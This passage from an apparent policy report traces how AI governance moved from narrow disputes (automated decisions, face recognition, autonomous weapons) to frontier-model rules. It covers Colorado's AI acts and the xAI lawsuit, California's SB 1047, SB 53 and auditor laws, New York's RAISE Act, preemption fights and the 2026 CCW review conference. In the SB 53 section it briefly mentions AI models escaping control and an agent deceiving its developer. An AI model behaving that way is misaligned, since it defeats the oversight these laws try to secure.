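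The Future of Life Institute's pause letter cited the OECD's principle that AI should not pose unreasonable safety risks, calling it "legal precedent" for demanding that advanced systems be safe. Nobody can enforce that principle, so "legal" is an exaggeration, but the citation shows how an early agreement can be useful to people with a much more ambitious aim.

In May 2023 the G7's leaders began talks on generative AI in Hiroshima, and that October they published a code of conduct for developers of advanced systems. The code explicitly builds on the OECD's principles. In it, the G7 asks companies to test their models, report the models' capabilities, and share information about incidents. Its list of risks includes weapons, models that copy themselves, and harmful bias, so governments could put both sides' concerns in one text. The OECD helped with the process and in 2025 began collecting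 companies' reports on how they follow the code.

Here the institution, its staff and its earlier text all carried over. The methods were weaker, because companies describe their own conduct and nobody checks it the way NIST checks face recognition software. The OECD also avoids military questions, which was one of Aguirre's reasons for wanting practice with a weapons treaty.

People designing stronger international bodies mostly looked beyond the CCW's talks on autonomous weapons for models. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed four institutional models and compared them with organisations for climate science, nuclear energy, civil aviation and particle physics. They acknowledged early work by the OECD and the G7, but found little international oversight or certification. The CCW talks were not among their main precedents, which is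 unsurprising because by then the talks had gone on for nine years without producing a treaty or an inspectorate to copy.

### An organisation that was there from the start

The Future of Life Institute organised the open letter on autonomous weapons in July 2015 and the pause letter in March 2023. Over those years it gained experience in recruiting famous signatories, attracting reporters and lobbying diplomats, so it seems at first to be an ideal case of carry-over.

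But the institute was concerned with advanced AI before it took up the weapons dispute. Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn, Anthony Aguirre and others founded it in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology. In January 2015, six months before the weapons letter, it held a conference on the future of AI and published a letter calling for research to keep increasingly capable systems beneficial. Elon Musk gave $10 million for that research the same month. The institute may still have used skills and contacts from the weapons dispute in its later work on advanced AI.

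The youth group Encode Justice is a better example. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020 to oppose a Californian ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with risk-scoring software, a use of AI similar to the one that made COMPAS notorious. In October 2023 the group signed a letter with the Future of Life Institute calling for three American policies to address both present harms and emerging threats. Its members had entered AI politics through a narrow dispute about automated decisions, and within three years they were campaigning for rules on the most capable models.

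## 2024 to 2026: US states move from automated decisions to frontier AI

In 2024, legislators in Colorado and California passed AI bills based on a long-established legal duty to take reasonable care. Colorado's bill, which the governor signed, applied to software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. California's applied to developers of the largest models, but the governor vetoed it. By mid-2026, however, both states had settled for laws that mostly require companies to disclose information.

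### Colorado's first law

Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 24-205 in May 2024. Byte Back (2026) calls it the first comprehensive state AI law in the country. The law required developers of "high-risk" systems, and the "deployers" who used them, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in fields such as employment, housing and lending. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) lists the other main duties, including a risk management programme, an annual impact assessment and disclosures to consumers.

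Most of these tools came from the older dispute over automated decisions. Canada already required impact assessments from its own departments, and the act gave some legal protection to companies that followed NIST's risk management framework. The act went much further than New York City's hiring law. A few years of enforcement would probably have given the attorney general's office staff who could read an impact assessment critically.

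Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed the state's AI Act with reservations and wanted legislators to revise it before it took effect. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, by Jenner & Block, recounts that they could agree only on a delay. In August 2025 they moved the starting date from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

The delay also made the act easier to undo, because opponents had two years to organise and most of Pierson's sources of lock-in take effect only once a rule is in force. In Colorado, no auditors had clients to lose, no inspectors had become good at the job, and employers who had not yet paid for assessments had no investment to protect.

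### xAI and the Justice Department sue

On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, in federal court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists six constitutional claims. xAI argued that the act compelled speech, burdened business in other states, was too vague to follow and denied people equal protection. It based the last argument on an exemption for discrimination meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". According to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026), xAI also complained that developers would have to build the state's preferred views into their systems.

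Two weeks later the federal government joined the case on xAI's side. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that the Justice Department had never intervened in a case against a state's AI regulations. The department objected that Colorado was making companies prevent even unintentional differences between groups. In its view, a deployer that has to watch for such differences will adjust its software by race or sex to remove them.

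That argument is somewhat persuasive, because changing the scores is the easiest way for an employer to improve a bad impact ratio. But the act required reasonable care rather than equal results, and an employer could also have responded by dropping a question unrelated to the job.

Both sides agreed to pause the case, and on 27 April a magistrate judge ordered Weiser not to enforce the act or open an investigation. The order also covers any replacement enacted in the same legislative session. It rules out enforcement for anything companies do until 14 days after the court decides on a preliminary injunction. xAI has not yet requested the injunction and has until 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules to do so. If the state adopted them on 31 December 2026, xAI could wait until 28 January 2027, and the judge would then need time to decide. Colorado's replacement law will therefore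 probably start with a period in which nobody can be punished for breaking it.

Polis signed that replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May. The lawsuit probably hurried legislators, as did the June deadline. According to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, legislators had been working on a revision since 2024, and the new bill had broad support in both parties.

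### The two Colorado laws compared

The new law applies when software "materially influences" a decision about someone's job, education, housing, credit, insurance, healthcare or public benefits, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. This covers more uses than New York City's law, which an employer can often avoid by treating a score as one factor among several. But the duties in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* are much lighter.

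| Duty or right | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | None, though existing discrimination law applies |
| Risk management programme | Required of deployers | None |
| Impact assessment | Every year | None |
| Developer's documents for deployers | Required | Required, covering uses, training data, limits and instructions |
| Notice before a decision | Required | Required, but a prominent public notice is enough |
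| Explanation after a bad outcome | The main reasons for the decision | The decision and the software's role in it, within 30 days |
| Correction of personal data | Yes | Yes, but not of scores or predictions |
| Human review | Where technically feasible | Where "commercially reasonable" |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Required | None |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |

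Suppose a warehouse company uses a program to rank 200 applicants and interviews the top 20. Under the new law, it must tell all 200 about the program, which it can do with a link on the application page. It must also write to the 180 it rejected. A rejected applicant could find out what kinds of personal data the program used, correct a wrong employment date and ask a person to reconsider. But the company does not have to check whether the program rejects more women than men, which the 2024 act's yearly assessment was meant to find out.

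Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes the change as a turn towards transparency and consumer rights. Holland & Knight (2026) notes new accommodations for insurers, lenders and healthcare companies. It also notes a stricter provision, which voids contract clauses that would make a developer pay for its customer's discrimination, or the customer pay for the developer's.

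The new law defines "meaningful" human review with unusual precision. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the decision, look at the primary evidence, and not simply defer to the software. Diplomats in Geneva had argued for years over what meaningful human control requires. Colorado's legislators had an easier case, since a rejected application can wait for a second look, but their definition would rule out the officer who presses "confirm" without understanding why.

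The legislature funded little governance capacity for a law that covers nearly every large employer, bank and landlord in the state. The budget clause gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, on the assumption that it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee, or two days of work a week.

The law also largely exempts general-purpose chatbots. It excludes a chatbot that nobody has marketed, configured or intended for consequential decisions, provided its usage policy forbids that use. The EU's governments had tried a similar exemption in 2022 that let a developer avoid the high-risk duties with a disclaimer. Colorado's version is easier to justify because an employer that set up a chatbot to rank applicants would probably still be covered. But the law gives the state almost no experience of supervising the companies that build the models.

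### Writing rules for January 2027

The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Weiser has to adopt rules by then. His office published a draft on 11 August and scheduled a hearing for 26 October, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The same rules implement a second law, on chatbots, which requires protections for minors and procedures for users who mention suicide. The office began with hiring and lending software and then took on chatbots too, a small example of institutional reuse.

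The hardest question was how to tell whether software had influenced a decision. Under a revised draft of 6 October, the state would presume influence if the decision-maker saw the software's output and the decision agreed with it. A company could rebut this by showing, for example, that a person had independently reviewed substantial other information. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, objected that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. It would cover a recruiter who saw the software's recommendation to reject an applicant but would have rejected the applicant anyway.

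The objection is fair, but New York City has tried letting employers decide for themselves, with poor results. Only the employer knows how its recruiters used a score, so it makes sense to ask the employer for the evidence.

The Chamber also wanted at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. Weiser's office offered only a non-binding promise to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. At the hearing, technology companies, banks and other businesses complained about the timetable, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*, while EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

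California's privacy regulations on automated decisions start on the same day. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they cover fewer systems, because they apply only to software that substantially replaces human judgement. But they give people more power over those systems, including in many cases a right to opt out or to appeal to a person. When the regulations start, California's first frontier AI law will have been in force for exactly a year. In the United States, as in the EU, rules for the newest models took effect before rules that legislators had started on much earlier.

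### Why California's governor vetoed SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 was the first serious attempt at a state frontier AI law. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, be able to shut a model down completely, and undergo a yearly independent audit. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

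Newsom objected that the bill set strict standards based on a model's size without properly considering whether it was used in a high-risk setting, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Laws on automated decisions classify systems by use in this way, but a model that could help someone build a weapon is dangerous even if no one has deployed it in a high-risk setting such as a hospital. Stix and Maas had worried that an early framing of AI might become fixed, and Newsom used the older framing as a reason to reject a bill written for a different technology.

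It is unclear how much this argument influenced the veto. Large technology companies and several members of Congress had lobbied against the bill, and Newsom might have vetoed it anyway. He departed from the argument exactly a year later, when he signed another bill that selected models by computing power, regardless of the setting in which they were used.

### What SB 53 requires

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to study frontier models. He presented Wiener's second bill, SB 53, as a response to their recommendations (Governor of California, 2025). SB 53 is milder than the bill he vetoed (Goodwin, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

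The threshold is still 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. The fullest duties fall on developers with annual revenues above $500 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) sets out what they must do:

- publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it;
- publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of its risk assessments;
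- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger;
- give employees who work on these risks a way to raise concerns anonymously.

A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without real human supervision, or escaped control. This definition does not cover unfair rejections by hiring software, even if they affect a million applicants.

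The law requires developers only to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks, according to the committee's analysis, and sets no standard they must meet. Local Law 144 likewise set no standard for bias. Both laws give outsiders something to check, which in this case is a published promise. But the maximum penalty is $1 million, or 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company in the top group.

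Legislators removed several provisions before passing the bill. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, set a penalty of up to $10 million, and protected contractors who reported problems. They also narrowed the definition of an incident, so that losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. An attack like the one on Hugging Face might not count unless the agent had also deceived its developer in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe.

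SB 53 goes further than the EU's law in covering models that a developer uses internally and has not released. Wiener wrote the bill around frontier developers from the start, so the gap in the EU's law does look like a drawback of building on a law for products.

SB 53 also overrides local rules on catastrophic risks from frontier models, so a Californian city cannot write its own, even for a developer headquartered there. By contrast, San Francisco did not need state approval to ban police face recognition.

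### New York, Illinois and Connecticut

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The original bill would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing it that December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to SB 53. The signed act requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

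The main addition is a new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department had handled automated decisions before. It investigated complaints that the Apple Card gave women lower credit limits, and in 2021 it found no unlawful discrimination. In 2024 it told insurers how to test their software for bias. The new office is the closest any state has come to assigning frontier AI to an agency that built its capacity by settling a narrow dispute. But the choice probably has more to do with the department's power over large companies and its experience with incident reporting, since it has required banks to report cyberattacks within 72 hours since 2017.

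California legislators assigned responsibility for frontier AI incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which normally deals with fires and earthquakes. They chose it over comparable candidates, including the state's privacy agency, which was then finishing its rules on automated decisions.

Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring yearly independent audits of major frontier developers (StateScoop, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). A month earlier, Connecticut's governor had signed an act that covers hiring software, frontier models, chatbots and synthetic content (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). Connecticut's Senate had passed bills on algorithmic discrimination in 2024 and 2025, but they died in the House. As in Brussels, legislators seem to have added frontier rules to legislation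 they had first developed for another purpose.

The order of events elsewhere does not suggest that states needed practice on automated decisions before regulating frontier AI. Colorado passed the most ambitious narrow law, and its two AI laws of 2026 dealt with automated decisions and chatbots rather than catastrophic risk. California passed the first frontier law without having enacted a general statute on automated decisions. Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom vetoed a bill to stop employers from leaving firing decisions to software. Legislators evidently remained interested in regulating hiring and firing after the frontier laws, because they passed another version of the bill in 2026. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes that version as unlike any other state's law.

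### California licenses the auditors

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws about the people who check AI systems. AB 1405 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a register of AI auditors by 2029, after which unregistered auditors may not carry out the audits the law covers. SB 813 provides for a smaller group of "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise.

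SB 813 changed greatly before it became law. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a bill under which a court hearing a lawsuit would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved private body had certified its model. By July 2026 that presumption had been removed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a seven-member commission to write audit standards, with a seat for the head of the state's accountancy board. The final law left the criteria to the Government Operations Agency.

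New York City required bias audits before anyone had settled how auditors should work or who was qualified to do the job. California is deciding who is qualified before it requires frontier developers to hire anyone. California's order seems better, provided that the state then adds that requirement, because otherwise developers won't have to use the experts on its register.

The software industry's trade group BSA objected, saying that legislators should establish where independent checks were necessary before building a system to supervise those who carry them out. It also said that SB 813 had few objective minimum qualifications, a strong complaint given what state auditors found when they reviewed New York's bias audits. BSA wanted accountability to concentrate on high-risk uses, as Newsom had argued in 2024. OpenAI supported both bills.

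### Where the tools came from

The legislative committee that examined SB 813 wrote a history of AI audits. It starts with an airline booking system that favoured American Airlines in the 1980s, then covers ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS and a biased photo-cropping tool at Twitter, and ends with two proposals from Anthropic. In 2024 the company proposed that governments develop outside testing gradually. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for mandatory tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and for the power to block models that failed.

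The committee's account is good evidence that legislators saw bias audits and frontier audits as one subject. It is weaker evidence that bias audits led to frontier audits, because Amodei drew his comparison with aircraft safety and the bill's drafters used accountants as a model.

| Tool | Frontier laws | Most likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | SB 53, RAISE Act | Developers' voluntary safety policies |
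| Report on each new model | SB 53 | Research on bias, by way of company practice |
| Incident reports | SB 53, RAISE Act | Cybersecurity law |
| Whistleblower protection | SB 53 | Employment law |
| Independent audits | Illinois's act, SB 813 | Accounting, product safety and bias audits |

The central part of SB 53 came from company policies. Several developers had published frameworks for dangerous capabilities before any state required them, and Wiener said that SB 53 would make such voluntary commitments enforceable, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*. This helps explain why the law contains so little about discrimination, which most of those frameworks also omit.

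A developer can satisfy part of SB 53, which requires reports on new models, by publishing a "model card". Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019 as short documents that would show how well a model worked for different groups of people. They wanted buyers to see gaps between groups that a good average could hide, like those *Gender Shades* had found. AI companies adopted the format and expanded it into long safety reports, and legislators then wrote it into a law on catastrophic risk. This is a clear case of a tool moving from a narrow dispute to frontier AI, although the companies were responsible for the move and much of the tool's original purpose was lost.

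Colorado's first law and SB 1047 both relied on a duty of care in 2024, but this is weaker evidence of borrowing. American courts have used reasonable care to judge accidents for well over a century, so either could have included the duty without using the other as a model.

### Who asked for the frontier laws

Encode (formerly Encode Justice), a youth group that began by opposing bail software, is the most direct link between the campaigns over automated decisions and those over frontier AI. It co-sponsored SB 1047 in 2024 and SB 53 in 2025. (In California, a bill's "sponsor" is often an outside group that helps to write it and lobby for it.) Encode's organisation and its interest in legislation came from the earlier campaign, but it hired some of its expertise in frontier AI. Nathan Calvin, one of its leading advocates, had come from the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm.

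Encode AI's argument changed too. In a letter urging Newsom to sign SB 53, the group warned against repeating the failure to regulate social media before it harmed children (Encode AI, 2025). The letter's first signatories included Design It For Us, a youth campaign on online safety, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy. The centre's founder, Marc Rotenberg, previously ran EPIC, which campaigned against police face recognition.

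The supporters of these measures overlapped slightly. The community groups behind San Francisco's face recognition ban were not prominent among SB 53's backers. EPIC's partners in Colorado's rulemaking were the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, which campaigns on children's use of technology. SB 53's other sponsors were the Secure AI Project, which works on frontier risks, and Economic Security California Action, which works on economic policy. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also listed TechEquity Action, which has long campaigned on automated decisions about workers and tenants, as a supporter of the bill. Oakland Privacy, which has long been involved in the Bay Area's surveillance disputes, also appears to have supported it.

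Such alliances fit Stix and Maas's idea that groups can agree on a policy without sharing reasons for it. Economic Security California Action, for example, could support SB 53 partly because the bill planned a public computing cluster, a reason unrelated to the risk of models escaping control. The September 2025 analysis described the supporters as a large coalition of civil society, labour and AI safety groups, plus Anthropic.

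Legislators also brought experience with automated decisions to frontier AI. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee that examined SB 53 and SB 813, had written bills against algorithmic discrimination since 2023. She also wrote AB 1405.

The opposition was in some ways more consistent than the support. Business associations fought SB 53, SB 813 and Colorado's law. But the industry split over frontier laws, and Anthropic backed one while OpenAI backed another, whereas employers, banks and landlords had a common interest in resisting rules on automated decisions. A frontier law binds only a handful of companies, some of which already do what it requires. That may explain why SB 53 passed an early Senate vote 37 to 0, while Colorado failed for two years to amend its first law.

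### Preemption

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The ban would have covered Colorado's discrimination law and the frontier bills then being debated in California and New York. Forty state attorneys general and many Republican governors objected. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

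Much of that majority came from support for narrow laws, but mostly on issues other than weapons, face recognition and automated decisions. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who led the final move to strike the moratorium, wanted to protect children online and preserve her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. Although few of these allies had any special interest in catastrophic risk, they preserved the states' power to regulate it. A co-sponsor of SB 53, quoted by Encode AI, cited the moratorium's defeat as a reason for California to act.

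Opponents of state AI laws then tried to put a ban on them in the annual defence bill and failed again. On 11 December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also directed federal agencies to look for ways to withhold money from states. The order singled out only Colorado's law, on the grounds that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false answers. Proskauer notes that the xAI case appears to be the first since the order in which the federal government has tried to overturn a state AI law.

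Colorado's law was an obvious target for an administration already fighting diversity programmes. It covered a very large number of businesses, critics could connect it to race, and it had not yet taken effect, so nobody could point to people it had helped. SB 53 had none of these weaknesses. The government's equal protection argument would not work against it, because a law about weapons and loss of control does not require anyone to compare racial groups.

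Narrow laws both helped frontier AI regulation and put it at risk. In 2025 they won votes that campaigners for frontier AI laws could not have won alone. In 2026 the best-known of them, Colorado's, drew a federal lawsuit. That may have protected SB 53 for a time, since the Justice Department chose a weaker opponent for its first case, but a quick defeat for Colorado would have encouraged the department to bring another.

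By October 2026, Congress had passed neither a general AI law nor a ban on state AI laws, according to Mills. Newsom and OpenAI both want national rules, and OpenAI has asked for mandatory requirements based on what models can do. Such a federal law could divide the 2025 alliance. If Congress offered strong frontier rules in return for overriding state laws on hiring software, people who fear losing control of AI might accept, but civil rights groups almost certainly would not.

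Courts could rule on frontier laws sooner. xAI's claims in Colorado about compelled speech and burdens on business in other states do not depend on race, and the company had already sued California over a law requiring developers to disclose their training data. SB 53 also makes companies publish statements, and most of their customers are outside California. If xAI wins in Colorado on either ground, developers can cite the ruling against SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

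## 2020 to 2026: the autonomous weapons talks reach their deadline, and the issue reaches frontier models

American states could pass an ambitious AI law and replace it two years later, but the diplomats discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva needed the consent of every CCW member to adopt rules or replace them. By the end of 2019, the GGE had eleven guiding principles and a deadline of December 2021, when the convention's review conference would meet. It missed that deadline, and the main question was still open when the next one passed in November 2026.

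### From a failed conference to a broader mandate

Many states came to the 2021 conference wanting to negotiate a treaty. That May, the ICRC, which had hesitated in 2019, had called for binding rules that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those designed to attack people, and limit the rest. Russia saw no need for new law, and the United States offered a non-binding code of conduct. The members could agree only on ten more days of talks in 2022, in which the group was to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures".

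In November 2023 the states party to the CCW gave the group a more definite task, to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to the CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2025). The group was to finish by the end of 2025 if possible, and report to the review conference in November 2026. A Dutch briefing, Netherlands and You's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, notes that this was the group's first three-year mandate.

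The phrase "without prejudging its nature" let both camps work on one document. Supporters of a treaty could treat it as a draft treaty, and opponents as draft guidelines. Stix and Maas had recommended that people agree on a policy and set aside their reasons for it. The states instead agreed to discuss the wording and set aside its legal effect, which was their main disagreement.

### Two tiers of rules

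In August 2024 the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a "rolling text", a working document revised as states proposed changes. The campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, warned that no state had to adopt the final version.

The text followed what diplomats call a two-tier approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons and restricts the use of all others. In the 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the first tier covers weapons that nobody could use lawfully, including those that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians and those whose effects a commander cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires.

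The second tier sets conditions. If an army sends 20 drones to destroy armoured vehicles without an operator approving each attack, its commander should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. The drones should not be able to change those limits significantly by themselves, for instance by learning during the mission. Someone should be able to deactivate them in time, or they should be able to destroy or disable themselves.

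The first tier adds little to existing law, which already forbids indiscriminate weapons. It also leaves out the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons designed to attack people, although one second-tier measure would restrict targets to military objects. The second tier's conditions are more useful because an officer or an engineer could check most of them. They resemble the limits in Sauer's frigate example.

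Two disputed points from 2019 reappeared in the rolling text. The drafters of the 2019 report had cut a warning about biased data, but the rolling text included a request that states reduce unintended bias, including in data sets. It also required "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combined the American term with the one that most other governments preferred. Under another clause, states were to guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it. This clause covers the officer who presses "confirm" without thinking, but it can do little unless officers have training and time to decide.

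### Growing support, and a weak forum

In September 2025, 42 states declared they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, according to Stop Killer Robots. By March 2026 the number had passed 70. The campaign counted 98 states in November, but that figure also includes governments that were only open to negotiating a binding instrument, so it overstates the growth.

Majorities were larger in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Its first resolution on autonomous weapons passed by 152 votes to 4 in December 2023, and its second by 166 to 3 a year later. The third, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), passed on 1 December by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. It asked the CCW's members to complete their set of elements "with a view to future negotiations". The United States voted for the first resolution but against the third. These votes show broad concern,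 but they are a poor measure of support for a treaty because the resolutions asked for so little.

The UN General Assembly could have started treaty negotiations itself, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. When the first resolution came up in 2023, one delegation told an Assembly committee that the text was meant to undermine the GGE. The delegation called the group the "only and best forum" and cited the guiding principles in support, although these describe the CCW only as *an* appropriate forum. An opponent of change was using an early, apparently harmless agreement to rule out an alternative, much as the theory of path dependence would predict.

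The CCW was in poor condition as a forum. In September 2025, three regional groups of states each said they could not find anyone to chair its annual meeting. Uganda's ambassador eventually agreed to chair it if it lasted no more than a day and skipped the general debate. The meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. Members were also still urging one another to pay their dues.

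### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. At a preparatory meeting the following week, in den Bosch called the agreed elements a "monumental result", according to the machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

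The agreed description of an autonomous weapon is probably the group's best work. In a United Nations transcript of the last day, the chair explains that the description depends on what a weapon can do. The group had considered and rejected proposals based on a weapon's intended purpose. Legislators in Brussels also moved from intended purpose towards capability when they wrote the AI Act, though neither group seems to have borrowed the idea from the other.

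The chair also explained how the description applies to a weapon that attacks several targets. A missile sent against a particular formation of tanks may fall outside the description, because officers have chosen the group of targets themselves. A missile sent to attack any tank it finds in a valley can fall within the description, because it selects which tanks to attack.

The states agreed on the words but not on their legal effect. Türkiye's delegate said for the record that "must" in the text referred only to states' existing duties, and that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty. The delegate also said that references to "control and human judgment" did not require constant human control. If "control and human judgment" was the final wording, the text no longer clearly requires a human to exercise the control. Russia welcomed the report, but it saw no convincing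 case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own methods of control.

### The review conference of November 2026

*UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (The Irish Times, 2026) reported that the United Nations and the ICRC had renewed their appeal in August. Before the conference, the ICRC asked for binding rules within a year, and Pope Leo supported the request.

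The conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia immediately objected to the agenda. The United States then proposed five more years of talks towards voluntary guidelines, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on reports by NPR and Politico. Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates continued informally. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts.

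Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the effort to obtain a binding protocol. Their proposal grew weaker through the week, as Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes:

1. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Thursday evening, the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
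3. On Friday afternoon, delegates discussed a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain.
4. That night, the protocol became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.
5. At about 2 am on Saturday, the draft said that states would negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", and no longer said whether it would be binding.
6. By 3:30 am, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

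Løvold supports a treaty, but press accounts agree on the outcome. The members announced their decision at about 4:30 am on 21 November. The GGE will draft an instrument by consensus in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only after the drafting is finished whether it is a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, said the effort to write rules had run aground.

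### Progress or failure

The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate "a significant step forward" in a press release quoted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Switzerland hosted the conference and its ambassador Julien Thöni chaired it, so the ministry had reason to praise the result, but the successive mandates give the claim some support. In 2021 the members asked for "possible measures", in 2023 for elements of an instrument, and in 2026 for an instrument. The group also now has an agreed description of the weapons and a list of safeguards to work from, neither of which it had in 2021.

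However, the new mandate keeps the verb the members chose in 2021. Russia reportedly refused "negotiate" because its delegation had no instructions to accept any negotiations. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Stop Killer Robots said the delay put civilians at risk. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called the result an "empty agreement" that would prolong discussions for years. Three days later, the president of the ICRC told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of war beyond human control.

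The critics have the better case. Supporters of a treaty have gained two years of drafting, but any state can still block a binding text in 2028. Meanwhile, humanitarian groups warn that military AI is advancing much faster than diplomacy (Foulkes, *Killer robots*, 2026). The drafting could still be useful if supporters take the text to another forum, as Canada did with landmines.

### Civilian AI agreements leave out the armed forces

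Governments reached several agreements on civilian AI during these years, and all the main ones excluded military uses. The EU AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to its preamble, public international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. The EU therefore left the matter to international law while its members were still trying to get that law written in Geneva.

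The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention excludes matters of national defence. The organisation's 1949 founding statute had already put national defence outside its remit, so the weapons dispute did not cause the exclusion.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and an annual dialogue between governments, and limited both to non-military AI. The Assembly has dealt with military AI in separate resolutions. Its 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons says that work on military AI should complement the discussions on those weapons.

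These exclusions made the civilian agreements easier to reach, but they also made the weapons talks less useful as a precedent. Negotiators on civilian AI had no reason to take up text about targets and chains of command. The weapons talks also stayed away from civilian AI, since the GGE had promised in 2019 not to hamper peaceful uses of the technology. Aguirre had expected civilian bodies to avoid military questions, and the record supports him on that point.

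The division is awkward for general-purpose models, because a company can sell the same model to a hospital and an army. Such a model is not exclusively military, so its developer would still have to meet the EU's duties for models. But neither those duties nor the UN panel would set rules for how an army uses the model.

People moved across this division more easily than rules did. Amandeep Singh Gill chaired the GGE when it agreed on its first principles, later helped run a UN panel on digital cooperation, and became the UN Secretary-General's envoy on technology in 2022. His office supported the advisory body that in 2024 recommended an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue on AI. This is the clearest case of carry-over from the weapons talks, and the kind Baum had hoped for, though some of the credit belongs to Gill's work on the digital cooperation panel.

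### The call for red lines

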